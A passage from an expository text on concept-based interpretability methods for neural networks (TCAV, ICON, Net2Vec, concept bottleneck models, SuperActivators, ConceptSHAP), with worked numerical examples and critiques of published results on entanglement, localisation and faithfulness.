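The pattern vector is correct only if the distractor is equally common with and without the concept. Suppose the photographer took most of the striped pictures in bright light, so that three in four striped images have a bright background, compared with one in four images without stripes. The mean activations are then (1.75, 0.75) for the striped images and (0.25, 0.25) for the others. The difference is (1.5, 0.5), which is the true direction (1, 0) plus half of the background's direction (1, 1). The derivative of the class score a2 along this vector is +0.5. The classifier's vector is still (1, −1), and the derivative along it is still −1. The true effect of stripes is 0, so the two methods err in opposite directions.

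Comparing striped and unstriped images with the same kind of background avoids the error. Stripes change the activations from (1, 1) to (2, 1) in bright images and from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the others, so the difference is (1, 0) both times. The species-balanced vectors in the bird test by Schnoor and colleagues use the same idea. This method requires labels for the second concept and examples of all four combinations of the two concepts. Reweighting can't help if the two concepts always occur together.

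Another way out is to stop looking for a direction and change the image itself. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, by Goyal and colleagues (2019), defined the effect of a concept as

effect = average of [f(image with the concept) − f(same image without it)]

where f is the network's output and everything else in the image stays fixed. In the four-image layer this average is 0 for stripes, however often stripes and bright backgrounds occur together. The earlier test with red and green bars used this definition. The paired images with and without a timestamp are the same kind of intervention, with the result read in a layer instead of at the output.

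Repainting a bar or printing a timestamp is easy, but enlarging the nuclei in a tissue sample without changing anything else is hard. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the edited images. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the quality of the edits, and a model trained on photographs in which two concepts occur together may change both when it is meant to change only one.

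### Red triangles

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied how correlated concepts affect TCAV in *Explaining Explainability*. They call a concept vector entangled with a second concept if images that show the second concept project further along the vector than images that don't. To produce entanglement deliberately, they built Elements, a dataset of synthetic images that each contain four objects of varying shape, colour and texture. Classes correspond to combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several classes. The researchers know which properties define each class, and an accurate network has to represent every property because nearly every combination of two or three has its own class.

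In one experiment, a separate small network was trained on each of three versions of a dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. Average cosine similarity showed no positive association between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two vectors were almost as similar to each other as two vectors for the same concept.

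Vectors for concepts that exclude each other pointed partly in opposite directions. An object has only one colour, and the vectors for red, green and blue had negative cosines with one another. The vector for red therefore also represents "not green" and "not blue". The effect was weaker in a version with six colours instead of three, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that natural photographs would show such neat groups.

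The TCAV scores for "striped triangles" changed as expected from the worked example. In the network trained on the first version, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In the network trained on the second, red also had high scores, although the class isn't defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues think this network is unlikely to use red, because it correctly recognised all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles.

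That argument is weaker than it looks, because in the second version red perfectly predicts that an object is a triangle. A network that treated red as additional evidence for triangles, while still recognising blue ones by their shape, would also make no mistakes on these images. Showing the network a red striped square and checking whether the score for striped triangles rises could separate the two explanations. Without that test, we can't rule out that the high score for red is partly correct.

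The choice of example images offers a simpler explanation for the score. The concept set for red consisted of images whose objects were all red, in shapes the dataset allowed, so in the second version every object in the set was a triangle. A vector computed from these images would contain "triangle" even if the network represented colour and shape completely separately. The analyst can't easily fix this by adding red squares, because the network has never seen any and its activations for them may be unusual.

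Natural images have the same problem. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the concept vectors closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a path or road. A high TCAV score for "hedge" could therefore reflect the model's sensitivity to roads.

### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors for related concepts before interpreting any TCAV score. If two concepts should be opposites, their vectors should have a lower cosine with each other than with the vectors for unrelated concepts. They demonstrated the check on a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. The concepts were signs dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular streaks and blood vessels, and features that should not matter, such as a ruler in the picture.

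With random skin images as the reference set, the classifiers for the medical signs were right only 50% to 65% of the time. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the most similar pairs of vectors were often those for opposite signs. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others.

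The likely cause is the shared reference set. Like the vectors for brown and black hair, those for regular and irregular vessels both contain what the two concepts have in common, in this case "has visible vessels". Some overlap is therefore reasonable, and 0.11 is not large, but the vectors clearly do not isolate regularity, despite their labels. A relative vector, which contrasts regular with irregular vessels, would measure regularity more directly.

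Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked plausible. Irregular signs counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores agreed across many layers.

They also reviewed published studies and listed nine that a check for entanglement could have helped, including the 2020 study of nuclei by Graziani and colleagues and the study of AlphaZero. The check is limited because a high cosine between two vectors doesn't show whether the network represents the concepts together or the example images mix them.

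### Why orthogonal vectors are not enough

Making the vectors perpendicular, by subtracting from one its overlap with the other, can fail to fix the problem even if the analyst knows the true direction of the background. In the example with bright backgrounds, that direction is (1, 1) and the biased vector for stripes was (1.5, 0.5). The overlap is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1 times the background direction, and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5). This points the same way as the classifier's vector, (1, −1), so the derivative of a2 is negative again.

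The subtraction works if the network encodes the two concepts at right angles. If the background moved the activations along (0, 1), the biased vector would be (1, 0.5), and removing the overlap would leave the correct vector, (1, 0). But networks need not encode concepts this way, and the colours in Elements had negative cosines. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) class forced orthogonality as a repair that treats one symptom. They attribute the underlying problem to analysing each concept alone.

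### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse all the concepts together. Their method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. It proceeds in these steps:

1. Collect the concept labels and the outcome for a set of test images in one table, record the layer's activations for the same images, and rescale every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
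2. Find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of concepts that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is known as partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for the next pair in the remainder. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and concepts.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weight and add them to a regression one at a time. Each concept receives only the variance that the concepts above it have not already accounted for.
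5. Add up each concept's share over all pairs. The shares and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

Suppose a layer has a single activation that depends only on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex in the test data. A regression on income alone would have an R² of 0.36, so income would appear to matter. In ICON, sex comes first and accounts for all the variance, which leaves none for income to explain.

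The ranking in step 4 is a convention, and it can divide credit unevenly between concepts that contribute equally. If the activation were the sum of sex and income in equal parts, each would account for 80% of the variance on its own. ICON would give 80% to whichever came first and 20% to the other, and chance differences in the sample would decide the order. Rane and colleagues accept this because they want a screening tool with few false positives. A real but weaker shortcut can lose credit to a stronger concept or to the outcome.

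### Tests of ICON

The first test used synthetic images with a known causal structure. The researchers used a pool of 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced what the network represented. They measured each concept's true importance by changing it in the simulation and recording how much of a layer's variance changed. Across 90 networks, with 500 images and 30 concepts per analysis, they scored each method by its distance from the true importance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

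In the last two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, a standard multiple regression did about as well, with 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. ICON's main advantage was that it was less affected by irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned to them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images. In the layer just before the output, the closest competitor needed about 5,000 to reach the same error.

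An error of 0.34 is still large. The true value in this test is a concept's share of a layer's variance, which measures how strongly the layer encodes the concept rather than whether the output depends on it. Evidence that the network uses a concept comes from following it through the layers to the output, and ICON did no better than ordinary regression at that in this simulation.

In the second test, Rane and colleagues added the circular outline of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019 and trained a VGG16 on each version. As the share rose, the lens's importance at the output, as measured by ICON, increased from about 0% to 43%. Early layers of a network trained without the lens also encoded it, because it was visible in the test images, but the signal disappeared over the last few layers. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas,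 the signal persisted to the output.

They then kept the clean network fixed and changed only the test images, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never seen the lens in training, so the lens should have had zero importance throughout. ICON kept it below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of total importance. The scores from a classifier-based concept vector and a covariance-based one, similar to the pattern vector, stayed high and drifted. A similar test with a timestamp gave about 9% for the covariance-based vector and between 0.5% and 11% for the classifier-based vector. The covariance-based vector was steadier but still wrong, as expected when the planted mark occurs together with another.

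The third test had no known answer. A network predicted binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, the network's output reflected mainly the person's sex, and whether the person binge drank added almost nothing once sex was accounted for. A probe also gave weight to body mass index and other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. The drop supports ICON's finding, although a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself, and about a third of the gain over guessing remained.

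A second brain network predicted age with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance of the network's predictions to true age and under 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, while the probe ranked employment status and sex highly. Rane and colleagues checked eight concepts that either method had placed in its top five after age. They could build a suitable test group for six of these, and shifting the concept changed the average error by no more than 0.069 years, or about 25 days. They also tested whether the predictions depended on each of the eight concepts after accounting for age and the other seven. The result was statistically significant for three concepts, which were ICON's top three after age.

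The match is less impressive because the ICON scores involved were only between 0.001 and 0.004. Systolic blood pressure, which both methods had in their top five, narrowly missed the significance threshold, with a p-value of 0.0065 against a limit of 0.00625. The concepts that only the probe ranked highly passed neither check, which is the stronger result.

About 22% of the variation in the predicted ages matched neither true age nor any of the 30 concepts. ICON's vectors, like the others in this section, rely on the assumption that a layer encodes concepts linearly. The remainder could therefore come from an unlabelled concept or from a known concept encoded nonlinearly, and the method can't distinguish the two.

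## Labelled birds: is the concept in this image, and where

ICON needs hundreds of images, but a measure of presence has to work on a single one. For example, researchers might use it to find out whether a bird in a photograph has a yellow throat, and where. People can answer both questions by looking, so researchers can test the measure against human labels.

### From feature maps to a mask

In an image network, the activations of one channel over all positions of a layer's grid form its feature map, a coarse picture of where in the image that channel is active. *Network Dissection* had matched concepts with single feature maps. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, combined many maps instead, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts to represent. For each concept, their method works as follows:

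1. For every channel k, find the threshold T that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all images and positions.
2. Mark the channel as "on" at each position where its activation exceeds T.
3. Learn one weight w per channel from images in which people have outlined the concept.
4. At each position, add up the weights of the channels that are on. The position belongs to the mask if the sum is positive.
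5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The weights are a concept vector with one entry per channel, and the same vector applies at every position. To score the mask, Fong and Vedaldi used intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area in both the mask and the outline) / (area in either of them)

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two areas don't overlap. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a rug gives a grid of six positions. One channel is usually on for fur and has a weight of 2 for "dog", and another is usually on for rugs and has a weight of −3.

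| Position | Fur channel | Rug channel | Sum of weights | In the mask | Dog there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | on | off | 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | on | off | 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 | on | on | −1 | no | no |
| 5 | off | on | −3 | no | no |
| 6 | off | off | 0 | no | yes |

The mask and the dog share three positions and together cover four, so the IoU is 0.75. The fur channel alone would also mark position 4, where the rug is shaggy. It would still share three positions with the dog, but together they would cover five, so the IoU would be 0.6.

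Fong and Vedaldi tested 682 concepts, mainly on AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the first convolutional layer, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of the concepts, and in the fifth layer for 76%. The exceptions mostly had few example images or covered less than 1% of the picture. For many images that contained the concept, the best single channel had an IoU of 0, often because none of its activations exceeded the threshold.

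The overall score adds up the intersections and unions over only the images that contain the concept, so a mask for "dog" isn't penalized for covering cats in photographs without dogs. The score therefore measures how well a vector locates a concept that is known to be present. To find out whether a concept is present at all, Fong and Vedaldi trained separate classifiers on each channel's average over the grid. These produced different vectors, so the best vector for detecting a concept need not be the best one for locating it. The closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" among the vectors for outlining, but "muzzle" and "paw" among the vectors for classifying. This may be because a visible paw is good evidence that there is a dog somewhere in the picture.

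### A classifier built from concept vectors

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested concept detection and location on the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which has about 11,800 photographs of 200 species. The photographs are labelled with 112 concepts, such as "black throat" or "hooked seabird beak", and the centre points of 12 body parts.

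They studied a type of classifier whose predictions all pass through concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then computes the class from that list alone, so that a user can read off which concepts led to the answer. Training one normally requires concept labels for every training image. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model, developed by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, avoids this cost by starting from a network that can already classify. It averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, which gives a list of activations f, and then computes

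u_j = c_j · f

score of class k = Σ_j θ_jk · u_j + b_k

Here c_j is the concept vector for concept j, u_j is the concept value, and θ_jk is the weight that links concept j to class k. Each concept vector comes from a support vector machine fitted to images with and without the concept. Only θ and b are trained on the species labels.

Aysel and colleagues rebuilt this model on a ResNet-18. Using 100 images with each concept and 100 without, it identified the species correctly 59.1% of the time, close to the 58.8% its developers reported. The original network, without the concepts, reached 75.4%. With only 50 images in each set, the best result was 34%.

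To locate concepts, Aysel and colleagues introduced concept activation maps. If E_k is the feature map of channel k and d is the number of channels, the map for concept j is

F_j = (1/d) · Σ_k c_jk · E_k

The map F_j is the dot product of the concept vector with the activations at each position, divided by d. Because f is an average over positions, the average of F_j over the grid is exactly u_j / d, so the map shows how much each position contributed to the concept value. It shows less reliably which part of the photograph was responsible, because each position in a late layer depends on a large area of the image.

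### Three scores

The concept global importance metric (CGIM) tests whether the classifier links concepts to the right species. For each concept, it computes the cosine similarity between the 200 weights θ_jk, one per species, and human ratings from 0 to 1 of the extent to which each species has the concept. A second version replaces the weights with the average concept values on correctly classified test images, and a third uses the product of the weights and these averages. All three can also be computed for one species over its 112 concepts.

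The concept existence metric (CEM) concerns a single photograph. It ranks the concepts by their local importance, θ_jk · u_j, which is the amount each concept adds to the score of the predicted class, and then checks the top l of them:

CEM = (number of the top l concepts that are in the photograph's labels) / l

For a photograph of an American redstart, the top five concepts were "white throat", "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white". Only "plain head" and "black throat" were in the labels, so the CEM is 0.4.

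The concept location metric (CLM) is the share of the top l concepts whose labelled centre falls inside the most active region of the concept's map. The region contains α/12 of the pixels, so α = 1 corresponds to roughly the area of one of the 12 body parts. The collection has no locations for the concepts, so Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part and used the centre of that part.

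### Results on the birds

The global scores were low. For the version based on weights, no species reached a cosine of 0.5, and scores for single concepts ranged from 0.64 for "solid tail pattern" to −0.63 for "black eye colour". The existence scores depended heavily on how the concepts were ranked. The table gives the share, over the whole test set, of top-ranked concepts that were in the labels.

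| Concepts ranked by | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, θ | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Concept value, u | 84% | 80% | 77% |
| Local importance, θ · u | 49% | 44% | 41% |

Aysel and colleagues base their conclusions on the last row, because the concept values alone don't determine the predicted class. By that measure, the most important concept was missing from about half of the photographs. It was present in 55% of the correctly classified ones.

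The location scores were barely above chance. The labelled centre of the most important concept fell within the most active twelfth of the image 13% of the time, the most active quarter 33% of the time, and the most active half 59% of the time. Random regions of those sizes would contain it about 8%, 25% and 50% of the time. Even this small advantage may come from photographers' tendency to put the bird near the middle of the picture, rather than from locating the concept. In one example the map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and in another the map for "blue crown" was brightest around the leg.

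### What a low score can mean

In the middle row of the table, which involves only the concept vectors and the photograph, the top concept was present 84% of the time. Multiplying by the weights lowers this to 49%, so the drop concerns attribution more than detection. The 84% is the most direct evidence on whether the vectors are poor, but it may overstate their quality. Concepts that most birds share, such as black eyes, would be right for almost any photograph, and the paper gives no comparison with randomly chosen concepts.

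Some of that drop may not be an error. Suppose "white throat" has a weight of −2 for the American redstart and a value of −3 in a photograph of a redstart with a black throat. The concept then adds 6 to the redstart's score. The absence of a white throat is good evidence for this species, but the CEM counts "white throat" as a concept that isn't there. Aysel and colleagues did not separate the concepts that mattered because they were present from those that mattered because they were absent.

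Another problem with the weights affects both the CGIM and the CEM. Adding the same number to a concept's weights for all 200 species changes every species' score equally, so the prediction stays the same. Suppose a concept value is 3 and the weights for two species are 1 and 0, so the concept adds 3 to the first score and nothing to the second. If 2 is subtracted from both weights, the concept lowers the scores by 3 and 6. The first species still leads by 3, but the concept now appears to count against it. This probably explains the score of −0.63 for black eyes. Nearly every species has them, so the human ratings are almost constant and the cosine mostly reflects whether the weights are positive or negative on average, which doesn't affect the predictions. Subtracting a concept's average weight over all species before computing the CGIM and the CEM would remove the ambiguity.

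Another possibility is that the network represents the concept in a way that doesn't match the human label. Aysel and colleagues give the example of hooves. Hoofed animals tend to walk on four legs and eat grass, so a vector for "hooves" may detect those features and have a high value even when long grass hides their feet. *Explaining Explainability* found the same entanglement for hedges and roads. It would explain why the maps spread over the whole bird, since the colour of a bird's throat is often correlated with the colour of its back.

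The grid also limits how precisely any map can locate a concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that GoogLeNet did worse than VGG16 at outlining concepts and attributed this to its coarser grid, which has 7 by 7 positions instead of 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid did better than VGG16. The last grid of a ResNet-18 is also 7 by 7 for photographs of the usual size. A twelfth of the image is therefore about four positions, and a bird's leg may fill only a fraction of one.

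Finally, the labels may be wrong or incomplete. A concept that an annotator overlooked counts as absent, and a map that correctly highlights a wing tip can miss the centre of the wing. Aysel and colleagues describe their matching of concepts to body parts as a best guess, and call the metrics sanity checks that don't measure how useful an explanation is. They tested one kind of model on one network and one dataset, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Editing the photographs would help to tell the possible causes apart. If repainting a white throat black barely changes the "white throat" value, the vector is at fault, regardless of the labels.

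### Ground truth from text

Human labels are expensive, and Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, used a language model in their place. Their method trains concept vectors from very few images with the help of CLIP, the model that matches images with text. The vector is adjusted until its cosine similarities with a pool of photographs resemble CLIP's scores for a description of the concept. They tested these vectors with a score they call concept-to-class accuracy:

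average of cos(v_c, ∇h_k) over all pairs of a concept c and a class k that ought to be related

The name is misleading because the score is an average cosine, not a share of correct answers. h_k is the score of class k. A pair counts as related if a separate language model rates the similarity of the two names above 0.6. In their networks, only a linear layer follows the activations, so the gradient is the list of weights for class k and is the same for every image.

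With 10 example images of each concept and 10 others, the average cosine in ResNet-18 was 0.06 for ordinary concept activation vectors and 0.25 for the new ones. Held-out accuracy rose from 69% to 77%. In a layer with 512 units, two random directions typically have a cosine about 0.04 away from zero, so the ordinary vectors were hardly aligned with the classes they should have matched. Both scores improved, so the new vectors are probably better, but the cosine would also rise if the vectors became less pure. If the vector for "stripes" took on other features of zebras, as it might from CLIP's scores, it would be more similar to the zebra weights and score higher.

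Suppose a network recognises zebras by the grass around them. A perfect vector for stripes would then have a cosine near 0 with the zebra weights, and so would get a low score for concept-to-class accuracy. The bird scores have the same limitation because the labels record what the birds look like, not what the network relies on. An explanation that correctly exposed a shortcut would do badly on all these measures. Agreement with people's expectations is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Testing faithfulness requires a comparison with the network's own behaviour, such as the checks against random vectors.

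### Vectors that depend on position

The bird classifier averages each channel over the grid before it uses a concept vector, so moving the activations to other positions doesn't change the concept value. Kim and colleagues instead flattened the grid, which gives each channel a separate weight at every position, so their vectors can depend on where the concept appeared in the example images.

Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, left and right. A picture with stripes on the left has activations (3, 0), one with stripes on the right has (0, 3), and one without stripes has (0, 0). If all the striped examples have stripes on the left, the difference of means is (3, 0), and a picture with stripes on the right has a projection of 0, the same as a picture without stripes. If half the striped examples have stripes on the left and half on the right, the vector is (1.5, 1.5), and both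 kinds of striped picture have a projection of about 2.1.

*Explaining Explainability* defines a vector as spatially dependent on two locations if every example with the concept at the first location projects further along it than every example with the concept at the second. To detect this without new images, the analyst puts the vector back into the shape of the grid and computes its length at each position over the channels d:

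norm at position (h, w) = √( Σ_d v(h, w, d)² )

Positions where the concept vector's norm is near zero contribute almost nothing to the projection, the directional derivative or the TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on their synthetic Elements images and on a ResNet-50. When they placed red objects only on the left of the example images, the norms were large on the left and close to zero on the right. When the objects could appear anywhere, the norms averaged over many runs were even across positions, although a single vector could still have larger norms at some positions by chance.

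The dependence can also help test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. The researchers trained a small network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. For that class, the TCAV scores for stripes and triangles on the left were high, while those for the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random vectors. They expected this, since the class depends on the side.

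In the melanoma network, the norms for the medical signs were concentrated at every layer in the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. As expected, the vector for "dark corners" had its largest norms in the corners in early layers, but the vector for "dark borders" was large mainly along the top edge, which suggested that the example images had more borders there than elsewhere. Randomly flipping the example images improved the vector's accuracy but changed its norms only slightly. The researchers concluded that the example images had been biased and that the network also seems to encode dark borders unevenly. The norms can't be used this way for transformers, although the researchers found preliminary evidence that vectors can depend on position there too.

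### The strongest tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words or small square patches of an image) and computes activations for each. To decide whether a whole image or text contains a concept, an analyst must combine the tokens' concept scores into one. Analysts usually use the average over all tokens, the last token, or a special summary token. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, argue that these methods all discard the best evidence, which lies in a few tokens with extremely high scores.

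Goldberg and colleagues scored each token by the dot product of its activations with the concept vector, then compared tokens inside labelled regions with tokens from inputs that lack the concept. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that handles text and images, at most about 40% of the tokens inside the regions at any layer scored higher than 98% of the tokens from inputs without the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one token that did. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, tokens on the dog scored fairly high for "person", but only concepts present in the image had extremely high scores. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these extremely high scores SuperActivators.

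Their explanation involves attention, the step in which a transformer updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. They consider an attention head, one of several units that do this in parallel, that reads and writes only along the concept vector. A token with score s_i then changes to

s_i + λ · Σ_j α_ij · s_j, with α_ij proportional to exp(γ · s_i · s_j)

where λ and γ are positive constants and the weights α_ij add up to 1 for each token. Suppose 18 tokens have a score of 0, one has 1 and one has 2, with λ = γ = 1. After one update the scores are 0.15, 1.62 and 3.46. Both gaps were 1 before, and they are now 1.47 and 1.84, so the strongest token has pulled away from the second faster than the second has from the rest. After many updates, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, the strong tokens all receive nearly the same update, and the relative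 differences between them shrink. The researchers argue that real networks have too few layers to reach that stage.

They found heads that partly fit this description for every concept in every model they studied, and removing those heads reduced the gap between the strongest tokens and the rest more than removing random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why a few tokens start out stronger.

### Choosing a threshold

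The detection rule is simple. The concept counts as present if the highest token score in the input is at least τ. To choose τ, Goldberg and colleagues used labelled validation inputs and took the value with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the rule detects. The other ways of combining token scores also had their layer and threshold tuned for each concept. Another comparison method was to ask the model directly whether the concept was present. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct with vectors from linear classifiers.

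| Dataset | Last token | Average | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
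| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest token beat the next best method by 6 to 14 points on every dataset. The last token did worse on COCO than a token picked at random, which scored 0.41.

The highest score would also work well if most tokens in the region stood out, so these results alone don't show that the evidence is confined to a few tokens. The researchers therefore varied τ so that different shares of the tokens inside labelled regions exceeded it. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5% to 10% exceeded τ, and a lower threshold included too many unrelated tokens. With the share fixed at 10% for all concepts, the rule still did better than the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. The exception was vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many components, only a few of them active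 at once. Their F1 was about the same whatever the share, probably because the training already produces sparse scores.

Longer inputs have more chances to exceed a threshold on the highest score, a problem that using the average score avoids. If one unrelated token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold τ, and tokens behave independently, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% for a text of 100 tokens and 63% for a text of 1,000. A threshold tuned on short texts may therefore be too low for long ones. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how well the scores rank inputs, as in the test of five hundred text concepts, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to set one.

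The strongest tokens also helped to locate concepts. Attribution methods such as LIME, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, estimate how much each token contributes to the similarity between the input's activations and a target vector. The target is usually the concept vector, but Goldberg and colleagues used the average activations of the SuperActivators in that input instead. With the concept vector as the target, nine attribution methods had F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.49 against the labelled regions in COCO, and between 0.25 and 0.40 in PERSUADE. The new target matched or improved the score for all nine on both datasets. In a kitchen photograph, the map for "person" had highlighted jars and pans, but with the new target it concentrated on the person.

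They also tested the maps by adding or removing the highest-rated tokens and recording how similarity to the target changed. The new target did better again. This comparison is harder to interpret, because each map was tested against its own target, and an input's activations tend to be closer to an average of some of those activations than to a vector computed from other inputs. The location results also cover only inputs that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator, so they leave out cases the detector missed.

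## Random vectors as a check on claimed influence

Researchers rarely know which concepts a trained network relies on, so they can rarely compare an attribution score with a correct answer. They can, however, check how an explanation known to be wrong would score. Pfau and colleagues did this with vectors from shuffled labels to decide which TCAV scores to believe. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) applied the idea to measures of faithfulness. If a measure rates random concepts as highly as correct ones, its score for a real explanation is little evidence of whether that explanation is faithful. They found that two published measures, one of which grew out of work on completeness, fail this check.

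### Completeness

A high TCAV score for stripes doesn't establish that stripes are enough to explain why the network labels photographs "zebra". Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to measure how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can reproduce. The steps are as follows:

1. Compute the dot product of the activations with each concept vector, at every position in the image, and set low values to zero. These are the concept scores.
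2. Train a small extra network to turn the concept scores back into activations for the layer.
3. Pass these activations through the rest of the original network and record how often it predicts the right class.

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores alone − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

If the original network is 90% accurate, the concept scores alone give 74% accuracy, and guessing gives 10%, then completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

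Completeness can detect concepts that a derivative misses. Suppose a class applies when an image has exactly one of two concepts, and the class score is a1 + a2 − 2·a1·a2, where a1 and a2 are the concepts' activations. The derivative along the first concept is 1 − 2·a2, which is 1 for class images with activations (1, 0) and −1 for those with activations (0, 1). If both kinds of image are equally common, the TCAV score is 0.5, so the concept appears irrelevant. Completeness is 1 for the two concepts together and 0 for either alone, because one concept by itself predicts the class no better than chance. Yeh and colleagues use a similar example to argue against first-order scores.

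To divide the credit among the concepts, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Their score, ConceptSHAP, is the average amount that a concept adds to completeness over every order in which the concepts could join the set. Written η for completeness and m for the number of concepts, it is

s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S with concept i) − η(S)]

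where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. Suppose completeness is 0.6 for stripes alone, 0.5 for a horse-like shape alone and 0.8 for both. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their ConceptSHAP is 0.45. The shape gets 0.35, and the two add up to 0.8. The number of sets doubles with each extra concept, so larger studies have to approximate the sum.

Yeh and colleagues also searched for concept vectors that make completeness as high as possible. They tested this on synthetic images with 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Users who looked at the image patches closest to each vector recognised all five shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for the best alternative. In a classifier of film reviews, four vectors reached a completeness of 0.97. High completeness is easier to reach in this case because the output of a two-class network depends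 on a single score, which a few well-chosen vectors can reproduce.

The film reviews also show that a concept's completeness differs from its influence on the output. The researchers added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review. Phrases that criticised a film directly ("wasting my time") lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10. Phrases with milder negative words such as "not" and "even" lowered it only to 0.36, yet their concept had the higher ConceptSHAP (0.31 compared with 0.28). The researchers suspect that milder words help the classifier with weakly negative reviews that direct criticism doesn't cover. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to correct predictions, regardless of how far it moves the score.

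### Insertion and deletion curves

Another way to check importance scores is to remove concepts and measure how the output changes. A deletion curve plots the class score as concepts are removed one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important. An insertion curve starts from an input without any of the concepts and plots the score as they are added back in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so analysts compare the areas under the curves.

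Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 3 and 1 to a class score of 9. Removing them in that order gives scores of 9, 4, 1 and 0, with an area of 9.5 under the curve. Removing them in reverse order gives 9, 8, 5 and 0, with an area of 17.5. Inserting them in the same two orders gives areas of 17.5 and 9.5. The deletion and insertion curves depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks the concepts, so importances of 100, 2 and 1 would produce the same curves as the correct values.

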